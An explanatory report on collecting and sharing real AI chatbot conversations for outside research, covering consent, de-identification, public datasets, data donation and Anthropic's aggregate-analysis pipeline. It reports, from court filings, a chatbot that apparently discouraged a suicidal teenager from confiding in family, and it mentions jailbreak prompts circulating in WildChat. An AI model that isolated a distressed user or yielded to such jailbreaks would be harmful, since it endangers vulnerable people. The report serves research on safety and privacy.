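# Independent repositories of real AI conversations: consent, privacy, representativeness and who should hold them

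## What records of AI conversations contain and why outside researchers want them

A repository of AI conversations is a lasting store of what people wrote to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and how the chatbots replied, with rules on who may use the records and for what. The companies that run the chatbots currently hold almost all such records. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes data on real-world use as "concentrated in a handful of labs" in *Enabling independent research* (2026).

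Some researchers and campaigners want a trusted store of conversations outside the AI companies. People who study AI safety could use it to see how the systems behave in ordinary life, without exposing the users. Safety here includes everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or replies that make a distressed person worse. Researchers who study social media can at least read public posts. Chatbot content is not public, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* points out, so outsiders have nothing comparable to observe.

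### Conversations people had for their own reasons

User-native interaction data are records of conversations that people had with AI systems for their own purposes. Much of the data researchers use to test AI systems comes from other sources.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method of scoring the answers. Nobody wrote those prompts because they needed the answers. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) criticizes current evaluations for being static and for assuming that every user has the same experience. Both are serious defects if the harm builds up over a long exchange with one person.

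Paid annotation is closer to real use because a person writes the messages, but that person is doing a job. In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of conversations between AI systems and crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. One of the tasks was to provoke harmful replies and pick the worse of two. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how much such conversations differ from others. They trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. The crowdworker conversations were the easiest to identify, with 86% classified correctly. Pay may not be the whole reason, because the datasets also differ in age, recruitment and the AI systems involved. Still, researchers who use paid conversations as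 a substitute for ordinary ones need to account for the difference.

Simulated users are AI systems that take the human's place in a conversation. Suh and Chang found that they inherit the peculiarities of the conversations they were trained on.

Paying people to share their conversations does not by itself stop those conversations from being user-native. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their ChatGPT histories. The participants had the conversations for their own reasons and were paid only for sharing them. This is usually called data donation, in which users deliberately give their own records to research, with or without compensation.

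### One record, field by field

The record below is invented. Its fields follow what researchers have found in real accounts or have said they need.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Account | Helen Marsh; email address; phone number; account number |
| Title | Telling work about tremor |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 23:52, to 15 April, 00:41; her ninth conversation on the subject in twelve days |
| Model version | The exact version in use, which changed after her sixth conversation |
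| System settings | The company's standing instructions to the chatbot; Helen's own request for warmth and no lectures about seeing a doctor |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations: veterinary surgeon, divorced in March, sister named Joan |
| User's text | She is the only vet in Tarrow who treats horses. Her hand shook during an operation on Monday. Must she tell the practice? |
| System's text | Employment rules, sympathy for her wish to wait, and agreement that Joan need not know yet |
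| File | Photograph of a neurologist's letter showing her date of birth |
| Location | Tarrow, estimated from her internet address |
| Feedback | A thumbs-up on the reply about Joan |

Exports of real accounts confirm much of this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes donated files with the user's name, phone number and email address, the text of both sides, the creation time and model for messages, uploaded documents and images, and the replies the user had rated. ChatGPT also has an internal memory tool that saves notes that may be useful later, and *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) recovered those notes from exported conversations. The research group Epoch AI, which collects ChatGPT exports through a web page, also mentions audio and billing files, but its page takes only the conversation file and leaves the rest on the user's machine. An export does not include chats the user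 has already deleted, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, so a donated conversation history, meaning the record of one account's conversations over time, may be incomplete.

It can still be long. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study gave 60 conversations, and a quarter gave 193 or more.

Settings are easy to lose. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots, including 98 from Character.AI, where users can create their own characters. The transcripts did not include the configurations, so the study could report only averages across characters that different users had made. Those averages are a poor basis for judging the company's own design. In Helen's case, a reader without the settings would not know that she had asked the chatbot to stop mentioning doctors.

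Public collections often keep much less than an export does. Each entry in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a public set of one million conversations, has an identifier, the model's name, the text, a language tag and a tag from an automatic check for harmful content. Helen's nine conversations would look like they came from nine different people. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *SHARECHAT* that existing public datasets remove the interface around a conversation, which itself shapes how people use the system.

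Adding more fields to the records would not always reveal a user's intent. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington, gives the example of a user who asks for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The same text could come from someone planning a fraud or someone dreading an awkward talk with an associate.

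### Raw, de-identified, anonymous and aggregate

The words for how much of a record someone gets to see matter a good deal in this debate, and people use them loosely.

A raw conversation is the full text of both sides, before anyone has summarised or tallied it. De-identification removes the direct identifiers. For Helen, that means deleting her name, email address, phone number and date of birth, and replacing the account number with a random code. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script to remove such identifiers on the donor's own computer before anything reached their servers. Linking a de-identified record back to a particular person is called re-identification. In Helen's case it would take no technical skill, because anyone who lives in Tarrow would still recognise the town's only horse vet.

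The test for anonymous data is much stricter. No one must be able to identify a person from the data by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. To meet this test, an editor would have to cut the town, the horses, the operation and perhaps the sister from Helen's record, and still could not be certain that was enough.

Aggregate output replaces the text with counts, percentages and descriptions of groups of conversations. Helen's conversation might be counted in a statement that 2% of April's conversations concerned telling an employer about an illness. If the group is large, that figure reveals little about her. It also doesn't show that the chatbot agreed she shouldn't tell her sister, unless somebody decided beforehand to count replies of that sort.

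A single study can use data at several of these levels. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), the data company Measure Protocol gathered ChatGPT and Gemini histories from paid volunteers. The researchers received de-identified text, worked mostly from classifications derived from it, and published only aggregates. They call the text "raw", although names had been removed before they received it. A promise that researchers will never see raw data, or will see only anonymous data, means little unless "raw" and "anonymous" are defined.

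### The information gap

Nicholas calls this problem the "use case information gap". Companies let outsiders attack their systems in search of harmful output, which is known as red-teaming. This shows what a system can be made to do, but not what users ask for or how often anything goes wrong.

He argues that regulators, who weigh a risk by its probability and severity, have to guess at the probability without records of use. They also cannot judge trade-offs. After tests found chatbots giving out false election information, including wrong polling places, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. Without knowing how many people ask Gemini about elections, and how they ask, nobody can tell whether this kept more false answers than true ones from voters. Regulators could also miss harms that no one has thought of. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules,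 partly because of TikTok, researchers and journalists could see it happening, but they would not see a chatbot recommend something equally strange in a private conversation.

In August 2024 Nicholas wrote that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs or meaningful usage patterns with outsiders. That is out of date, since OpenAI now publishes regular aggregate figures on ChatGPT use and Anthropic has let three outside groups query its data. The complaint now is that outsiders cannot check the figures. In an article by the journalist Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says of the companies' reporting, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Omissions are a particular worry. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) observes that recent company reports do not mention erotic content, so a reader who has only the reports cannot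 tell whether such use is rare or the companies left it out. Apart from company reports, outsiders who want to monitor systems after release rely on databases of reported incidents, public tests, and chat data that *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls "old or overly aggregated".

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, restated the problem in 2026 from the perspective of psychology and medicine. It said clinicians can observe a single session but cannot study how a chatbot affects someone over weeks and months. It also said independent evaluators cannot verify companies' safety claims about new models, and psychologists cannot look for kinds of harm that do not yet have a name.

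Its main example is Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024. According to his family's court filings, it became a confidant over the following months, discouraged him from talking to his family, and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. The Center advised the family's lawyers, and the filings present only one side, so the Center's account of what caused the death calls for some caution. Whatever the cause, the public knows how those conversations developed only because his family looked for them and then sued. A single case also cannot show how common such conversations are, which is the question Nicholas wanted answered.

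The two organisations want somewhat different data. Nicholas mainly wants chat logs, with metadata such as times, system versions and refusals. He leaves out information about the user, including location and device, because it makes re-identification too easy. The Center treats transcripts as the bare minimum. It would also like to follow "an anonymized user across multiple sessions", to know what memory and other features contributed, and to relate the text to demographics, health scores or measures of loneliness. A clinician could reasonably want all of this, but if a code links Helen's nine conversations and the record includes her age and a loneliness score, the record is de-identified at best, and each addition makes her easier to find. Most of the fields that would be most useful for studying slow psychological harm also make the data dangerous to hold.

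### Four jobs, and four answers

Giving researchers access to conversation records involves several jobs that different bodies can do: collecting the records, holding them, deciding who gets access and in what form, and checking on the holder. The holder keeps custody of the records and is legally responsible for them. Access can take the form of a download, an answer to a question about the data, or use of a controlled research environment, a secure system in which approved researchers analyse data that they cannot take away and staff check results before release.

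Existing projects divide this work differently. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited their own donors and received the files on their own servers. In the study that used Measure Protocol, a commercial firm collected the data and the researchers ran the secure system. Anthropic collected and held the conversations in its pilot and chose the three research groups, while Imperial College London audited the privacy of what the company released. Deciding on access can be difficult even for a small project. *Public AI Data Flywheel*, a scheme for sharing chats to improve publicly run AI, lets users either contribute only to aggregate counts or make chosen chats public. Its first version does not offer the intermediate option of private access for researchers.

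Checking the data that companies share is easy to forget. The Center for Humane Technology notes that researchers who rely on a company must trust that the data it shares are accurate and complete. Auditors therefore need to check whether embarrassing records are missing, as well as whether any names have leaked.

There are four main positions on who should do these jobs. The first is to collect conversations directly from users and store them independently of the companies. The second is to leave the conversations with the companies and have them answer outsiders' questions with aggregate results. The third is to legally require companies to give access to vetted researchers, whom a regulator or committee has approved to see specified data. The fourth is to build no central store, because gathering so many private conversations in one place would itself be dangerous. Some advocates hold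 more than one of these positions. For example, the Center for Humane Technology wants researchers to press the companies for answers and also to collect donated conversations in case the companies don't respond.

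## Collections built without the companies

Researchers have the most experience with the first of the four positions, collecting conversations from users. Since 2023 they have gathered several million conversations without any AI company supplying them. Some offered people a free chatbot and kept the logs. Others copied conversations that users had posted publicly, or asked users to donate their histories.

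### The case for independence

A company that reports on the use of its own chatbot decides which questions to answer. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT conversations into 24 topics and publishes each topic's share. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same topics to the chat histories donated to them, then used software to group similar conversations without preset categories. They found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and health and wellness in India and Brazil. OpenAI's scheme places all of these under broader headings. "Practical Guidance", for example, covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI was hiding anything, since a scheme meant to work for hundreds of millions of users has to be coarse, but readers who have only the published shares cannot separate the uses grouped under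 a heading.

Independent collectors can also compare companies, which no company can do from its own logs. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected histories from users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They took 1,000 opening messages that contained no personal information and sent them to a model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The extra searching did not clearly improve Claude's answers. When the researchers switched search off for those 825 messages, the answers scored slightly higher for factual accuracy and slightly lower for completeness.

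Outsiders can also check the results from these collections. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* reports 154 languages in its million conversations, while *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) lists 65 for the same dataset. The two teams used different language-detection software, and Zhao's team, at least for its own data, ignored any language with 100 prompts or fewer, so both figures may be defensible. *WildChat* also gives two totals for its own conversations, 1,039,785 and 1,009,245. Anyone with the files can settle these small discrepancies in an afternoon, whereas a reader who doubts a number in a company's report can only ask the company.

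Open data also lets people study questions the collectors never planned. Four papers used WildChat without having to ask OpenAI for the conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) searched it for personal details users had disclosed. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 of its conversations to study how exchanges go wrong. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) used its timestamps, accurate to the second, to study whether response times affect how long people keep chatting. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public tool for searching the conversations. In July and August 2024, people at 962 internet addresses opened it more than 18,000 times.

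The collectors still depend on the companies in other ways. WildChat ran on OpenAI's models, and its makers suspended the GPT-4 version from July to October 2023 for budget reasons. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* thanks Google and Microsoft, among others, for gifts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted their conversations with an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that the same vendor then supplies both the product and the tool used to measure it. These ties don't give a company a say over the findings, but a company could make the work harder, for instance by raising a price or closing a service.

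### Free access in return for logs

To build the WildChat dataset, Zhao and colleagues offered two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. One passed messages to GPT-3.5 and the other to GPT-4. In return, visitors let the team keep and publish what they wrote. Visitors did not need an account or have to give personal information, according to the project page of the Allen Institute for AI, the American research institute that publishes the dataset.

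Visitors had to agree twice before they could chat. On the opening screen, the team said it might collect their messages, the chatbot's replies and technical details about their device and connection. It said it might use the data for research, to improve the service and to develop products, and might share or publish it. It set no fixed date for deleting the data. Visitors then had to click "OK" on a pop-up stating that "my data may be published or shared".

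The server logged each exchange separately, so the team rebuilt the conversations by matching exchanges on the earlier text they contained, the IP address and the browser details. This produced 1,054,528 conversations. The team held back 14,743 for a benchmark and released the rest under the institute's own ImpACT licence, after a review by its lawyers.

Before the release, software removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. The paper lists ten languages for this step, but the conversations contain at least 68. The team also replaced each IP address with a scrambled code and the user's country and state. Zhao and colleagues concede that a researcher could link one user's conversations, because the same address always produces the same code. They still say that tracing a conversation to an individual is not feasible, which is a strong claim for free text.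 *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that some users had still shared personal and sensitive information. Later research on re-identification also casts doubt on the claim.

The successor, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and adds conversations with newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and o1. *Bowling with ChatGPT* gives its size as 4,743,336 conversations, while Yan and colleagues give 3,199,860 for WildChat. The lower figure probably counts only the public release, which leaves out conversations that automatic checks flagged as toxic. If so, the public version lacks about a third of the collection.

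This filtering is a serious loss for safety research. In the original WildChat, at least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages, though both flagged only 3.73%. Most of what OpenAI's detector flagged was sexual. In April and May 2023, the chatbots' messages were toxic more often than the users' were. The chatbots' rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update on 27 June. They also counted jailbreaks, prompts that users copy from the internet to get past a chatbot's refusals. One appeared 3,903 times, and 62% of the replies to it were flagged. A researcher with only the filtered release could not repeat this work for later models. Bad medical advice would mostly remain in the release, since the detectors look for sexual, hateful or violent text.

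*LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains conversations collected between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use, with no second consent prompt like WildChat's. The team tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information but otherwise published the text as written, and deliberately kept unsafe conversations. OpenAI's detector flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, and the team found many harmful ones that it had missed.

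The collection is less useful for studying the commercial systems that most people use. Almost half its conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, while 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Many visitors were also trying the models out, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, with a surplus of hostile and explicit prompts. The makers considered releasing new data every quarter, but said they would need sponsors to pay for the computing and upkeep.

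Governments can pay for such a collection. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French public service that sends each question to two unnamed models, lets the user vote for the better answer and then names the models. Users tick a box to allow reuse of the data. By February 2026 the service had collected more than 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French. Its code is public, which allowed *Worth the Wait?* to establish that the server sometimes replayed stored answers instead of requesting new ones.

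Termignon and colleagues also handled personal details differently. An AI model screens every conversation, and the service drops the whole conversation from the published data if the model detects such details, which removes about 5%. The team considers blacking out words too risky, because the software may miss some and the remaining text may still identify someone, as it would Helen Marsh, the horse vet in the invented record. The French method would delete all nine of her conversations if the screening worked. But people who confide in a chatbot tend to give personal details, so the method probably removes many of the conversations that a researcher studying emotional harm would want most.

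### Conversations that users made public

Most large chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. Researchers can collect these pages without running a chatbot or recruiting anyone.

ShareGPT was an early browser plug-in for publishing ChatGPT conversations, and it gathered more than 400,000 of them. Other people scraped about 90,000 of these through its API before the API closed, according to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K*.

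ShareChat uses the companies' own sharing links. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, for addresses in each chatbot's sharing format. A program opened every page in a browser, expanded hidden sections such as a model's displayed reasoning, and saved the result. The researchers then removed personal details with the same Microsoft tool used for WildChat, and had an AI model check the removals. The dataset has 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated from April 2023 to October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of them and Claude for only 946.

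These conversations have two advantages over WildChat's. They took place in the companies' own products rather than in a stripped-down interface. Users also decided to publish them only afterwards, so the prospect of being studied probably had less influence on what they wrote. The drawback is that users chose which conversations to share.

Users' choice of which conversations to share affects comparisons between companies. Yan and colleagues used an AI model to judge how often each chatbot fully met the user's requests, and the figures ranged from 67% for Perplexity to 88% for Claude. The judge agreed with human readers 87% of the time, which is good enough for a rough ranking. But users may share successes from one service and absurd failures from another, so nobody knows how far the figures hold for conversations that weren't shared.

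*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat and adds new conversations every week. By 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine services, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. About 31% of their web addresses came from ShareChat's list, and the rest came from web archives, code-sharing sites and posts on Reddit, Bluesky and WeChat. More than 100,000 of the conversations date from 2026, making the collection far more current than WildChat-4.8M. Its makers say they built it because existing public datasets lag by months and often leave out harmful replies, which makes it harder to test safety monitors on real conversations. They screen out material that sexualises children. AI models flagged 6.15% of the conversations as harmful, with much higher rates for Grok than for ChatGPT. *sharetrawl* warns that people tend to share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

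When a user withdraws a public link, the copy of the conversation in *sharetrawl* remains. To have it removed, the user has to learn that the dataset exists and post the conversation's address in a discussion on its page. Many people who share a chat with friends will never do either. Whether posting a link amounts to consent to research is a separate dispute.

### Donated histories

Neither method shows much of how one person's use changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that almost 95% of WildChat-4.8M's users had only one conversation in the dataset, and a shared link is designed to show a single conversation. To get whole histories, researchers have to ask account holders for them.

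The study collected a dataset called InVivoGPT, and its method has become a model for others. It relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their files from OpenAI and uploaded them to a website the researchers had built, which gave instructions for each step. They had to share their conversations, but uploaded documents, feedback and lists of shared chats were optional. The researchers did not collect the file with the account holder's name and contact details.

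Participants then answered a survey about themselves and their use of chatbots. They received $2 for the survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 for everything else. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 300 people gave 138,231 conversations containing about 825,000 exchanges, the oldest from December 2022.

The researchers compared the donors with 300 of the heaviest WildChat users, chosen by the same thresholds. The donors' conversations averaged 6 exchanges, compared with 2.6 in WildChat, and their activity spanned 714 days, compared with 333. Over these longer records, the share of conversations in which a user took up at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. Researchers who worry about chatbots gradually steering people need this sort of evidence, which is hard to get from single conversations.

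Amani and colleagues extended the method to other companies' chatbots. Their data come from 613 people: 310 ChatGPT users, including the InVivoGPT donors, and about 100 users each of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The exports include the searches that each chatbot ran and the results it received, which users often do not see.

A commercial supplier can do the recruiting instead. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* used data that Measure Protocol supplied from 2,626 people in the United States, including more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. That is almost nine times as many people as InVivoGPT. The researchers depend on the supplier's account of how it recruited them, but a data company has less obvious reason than an AI company to make a chatbot look good.

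Some projects offer donors something other than money. MIT Media Lab's *AI Wrapped 2025* gives people in the United States a playful summary of their year with AI. It de-identifies and analyses their conversations without storing them. This leaves no collection to leak or misuse later, but it also means nobody can return to the conversations with a new question.

People's willingness to donate limits all of these collections. In a donation study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated.

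### Plug-ins

Browser plug-ins can collect conversations without an export file. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) presents one that copies conversations as they happen, from ChatGPT and many of the free chatbots on Hugging Face. A banner at the top of the page shows that the plug-in is recording and has a button to stop it. The plug-in stores each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can reread, rate or delete it. It then sends the remaining conversations to a server, where a script removes names, addresses and phone numbers. The team publishes the conversations from time to time.

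The delay is a good idea because someone who has just told a chatbot about a divorce may feel differently the next morning, when they can still withdraw the conversation completely. Each user also has a random code, which lets them ask for removal later without giving a name.

Few people had installed the plug-in when Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote about it. Their ShareLM collection combined the plug-in's contributions with existing datasets such as WildChat, which supplied most of its more than 2.3 million conversations. Plug-ins also tend to miss conversations on phones. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used a plug-in differently, to export each participant's past Character.AI chats once. The plug-in processed the chats on the participant's computer and produced a file to upload with a survey.

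### The right to an export

Donation depends on companies providing a download button. In the European Union they have a legal duty to give people their data. Elsewhere they often do so only by custom, and half of the InVivoGPT donors lived in the United States. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, warns that the custom may not last, because companies have a commercial interest in locking users in. He works for the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes the transfer of personal data between services. It wants AI companies to let users download their data, including any personal data used to tailor the chatbot to them, in a structured, documented and machine-readable format.

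What counts as the user's data is less clear. The Data Transfer Initiative's earlier article, *Digging in on personal AI portability*, includes what the user typed, what the system answered and what the system observed, for example through a camera or screen recording. It excludes data that the company derives from these for its own use. Under that rule, an export could omit a company's estimate that a user is fourteen or in distress. A researcher would need that estimate to tell whether the company had noticed a problem and done nothing. The article also identifies a loophole in which a company could process what it observes, delete the original and then say there is nothing to export.

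In late 2023, researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media & Politics proposed that companies such as OpenAI make it easy for users to donate conversations to research. They noted in *Beyond Red Teaming*, published by Tech Policy Press, that plug-ins are expensive to build and work badly on phones, especially iPhones. Scraping carries legal risks, and Facebook had threatened colleagues at the university over a tool that consenting volunteers installed. The researchers' experience with social media also suggested that each extra step puts people off and makes the sample worse. They argued that donation would help the companies too, because the public otherwise hears mainly from people trying to make chatbots fail.

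They also argued that chatbots raise no complex privacy problem, because a conversation has no other participants and OpenAI's terms give the user ownership of both sides. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because owning the text does not settle what a user may reveal about other people. Helen's conversations mention her sister Joan and include a photograph of a neurologist's letter, and neither Joan nor the neurologist consented.

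The practical proposal is more convincing. Donors to InVivoGPT had to request a file, wait for it, download it and upload it somewhere else, and a donation button would spare them those steps. But it would also give the company more control over which records reach researchers, and in what form.

### Open, gated and closed

The collections differ most in what happens after the researchers have the text.

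| Collection | Size | Period | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M | 4.7 million conversations, probably fewer in the public version | April 2023 to July 2025 | The public, except for conversations flagged as toxic |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 1 million conversations | April to August 2023 | The public, including unsafe text |
| compar:IA | Over 600,000 prompts by February 2026 | Since October 2024 | The public for the filtered set; approved researchers for the raw set |
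| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | April 2023 to October 2025 | The public, for non-commercial use |
| *sharetrawl* | 244,484 conversations | Updated weekly | People whom the makers approve |
| InVivoGPT | 138,231 conversations | December 2022 to January 2026 | The research team |
| Measure Protocol's histories | Over 1.1 million prompts | July to October 2025 | Authorised researchers |

An open download makes results easiest to check, because even a student with no budget can test a professor's result on the same text. But nobody can undo the release, because every download puts a copy on a computer that the publisher does not control, and other people copy from some of those copies. ShareLM users accept terms which state that they can ask for removal at any time, but that someone has very likely saved an old version already.

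The copies are easy to find. ShareGPT's data interface closed long ago, but its conversations are still on Hugging Face. The *Wildchat* page in the catalogue of UMass Unity, a university computing cluster, lists a copy taken in July 2024 from an account that does not belong to the Allen Institute. If the institute deleted a conversation, it would stay in that copy unless somebody at the university heard about the deletion and removed it there too. WildChat is also part of the ShareLM collection, and ShareChat is part of sharetrawl. Deleting a conversation from a dataset also does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained it on ShareGPT conversations.

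Publication cannot be undone, so a team has to judge the risk before release, for all later readers and all the methods they may have for identifying people. A team that withholds its data can still release them later if the danger turns out to be small.

Gated release is the usual compromise. The files are on a public website, but readers have to accept conditions, and sometimes wait for approval, before downloading them. WildChat was gated this way in 2024, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The conditions for *sharetrawl* are fairly strict. Its makers review each request by hand and approve only research use. Applicants promise not to identify anyone or infer sensitive facts about them, not to use the data commercially or pass them on, and to delete any conversation that the makers tell them has been removed.

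This has some value. The makers can turn people away and have a list of who received the data, which the publisher of an open file lacks. A university researcher who breaks a signed promise risks trouble with an ethics board. Careful people will also read and follow the conditions.

Once sharetrawl's makers approve a user, they can tell that person to delete a conversation, but they cannot check whether it was deleted. They also cannot tell whether the user passes the file to a colleague or tries to work out who wrote a conversation. Many records include the public post in which the makers found the link, so finding the author may take one click. Nobody seems to have measured how often people keep their promises to follow rules on deletion, sharing and identification.

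Licences protect users even less. ShareChat and sharetrawl carry a licence that forbids commercial use and requires credit. The makers of sharetrawl acknowledge that the licence covers only their compilation and labels, because users and AI systems wrote the conversations. The licence also doesn't protect Helen from a neighbour who reads the file for fun.

Even a working gate can't control access to a dataset that is also available without one. In France, 778 people requested access to compar:IA's published datasets on Hugging Face, but the government's data site offers the same datasets ungated. The team surveyed the people who had requested access and received 25 answers, so it knows little about what most of them did with the data. This may not matter much for the filtered conversations, but it would for the raw ones, which the team releases only through the gate.

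The teams with complete histories have mostly decided not to release the text. InVivoGPT's researchers do not share it with third parties and will delete it within three years of the project's end. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also keep the text private, but give partial access to academics who sign an agreement. Amani and colleagues publish their code with invented sample data. These decisions are sensible because a whole history can reveal far more than one chat, but they give up much of what made independence attractive.

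Amani and colleagues added ten people to InVivoGPT's 300 ChatGPT users. They report about 5,500 more conversations than InVivoGPT but about 135,000 fewer exchanges, although both papers define an exchange in the same way. There may be a simple explanation, such as a filter that Amani's team applied. An outsider could resolve a discrepancy like this in WildChat by counting, but here they have to ask the researchers, just as a reader of OpenAI's report has to ask OpenAI.

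Donors may be unable to withdraw their conversations even when the text is kept closed. The donors in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) could not have their histories deleted afterwards because the researchers had kept no link between a person and a file. The lack of a link also protected donors if the data leaked. ShareLM's random codes allow removal, but they link all of a user's conversations to one another.

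Researchers who withhold the text of conversations can still publish more than their results. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of how French users choose between answers, draws on conversations from compar:IA, which restricts access to the text. The study's public files contain measurements for each comparison, such as its topic, time and outcome, but none of the words. Outsiders can use these files to rerun the statistics, but they have to apply for access to the text to check whether the topic labels fit the conversations.

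The study also names the exact version of the dataset it used, so that anyone with access can start from the same records. Sharetrawl's makers cannot always offer this. When they remove a conversation at someone's request, they also delete every earlier version of the dataset, because the old files would still contain the conversation. This is right for the person who asked, but it means nobody can download the exact data behind an earlier study again.

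## Companies keep the conversations and answer researchers' questions

AI companies already have the conversations that independent collectors must persuade people to share. Supporters of the second position want the companies to answer researchers' questions by analyzing the conversations on their own computers and releasing only aggregate results.

### The companies' case

The companies have more data, and more recent data, than anyone else. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, used 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. WildChat-4.8M took more than two years to gather about a third as many conversations. Anthropic (2026) now samples Claude conversations every day for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, and can study how use changes from hour to hour.

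The companies can also see ordinary use of their own products, whereas free public chatbots attract particular kinds of user. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared a million Claude conversations with the two best-known public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat had a large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the models. Coding was common in all three.

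The main argument for companies keeping the conversations is privacy. If the text never leaves the company's servers, outside researchers can't leak it, lose it or recognise someone they know in it. Anthropic also argues that sharing nothing would do harm, because society would have to adapt to AI without knowing how people use it.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic has published the most detail about its method. Tamkin and colleagues introduced the system as Clio, and the company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. A study goes through these steps:

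1. The system draws a random sample of conversations from a chosen product and period.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it, with instructions to leave out private details. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Ordinary code handles simple facets, such as the number of messages.
3. For a multiple-choice question, the system counts the answers. For an open question, it converts each written answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm puts similar answers into groups, called clusters.
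4. The system drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
6. An AI model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
7. If the results are going to outside researchers, Anthropic staff read every title and description first.

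Suppose the sample included one of Helen Marsh's conversations. If Claude were asked what the user wanted, it might write that she was deciding whether to tell her employer about a possible illness. This answer should leave out her town, her sister and the horses. It would then be grouped with many similar answers, and a researcher would see only the description of the group.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy steps on 5,000 conversations, using an AI model to check for private information. About 10% of the raw conversations contained some, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

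Staff also read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests. In another test, the system sorted about 19,500 artificial conversations into the right broad topics 94% of the time, but this fell to 84% for artificial conversations about harmful subjects. These are good results for finding out what people talk about, but they don't establish that Claude can judge how a user felt or whether a reply was wise.

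Anthropic's safety staff use a less restricted version, without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. A few authorised people can then read conversations the company has flagged. The staff found a network of automated accounts this way, which were producing text to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke the rules. Outside researchers cannot go from a suspicious cluster to the conversations in it.

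### Following one question

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) defined four levels to measure how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude. "Ephemeral" tasks are private and easy to undo. "Operational" tasks carry moderate stakes, usually within a team. "Consequential" tasks affect outsiders, are hard to undo or could cost an organisation a lot. "High-stakes" tasks are irreversible or could have severe public, financial or legal effects.

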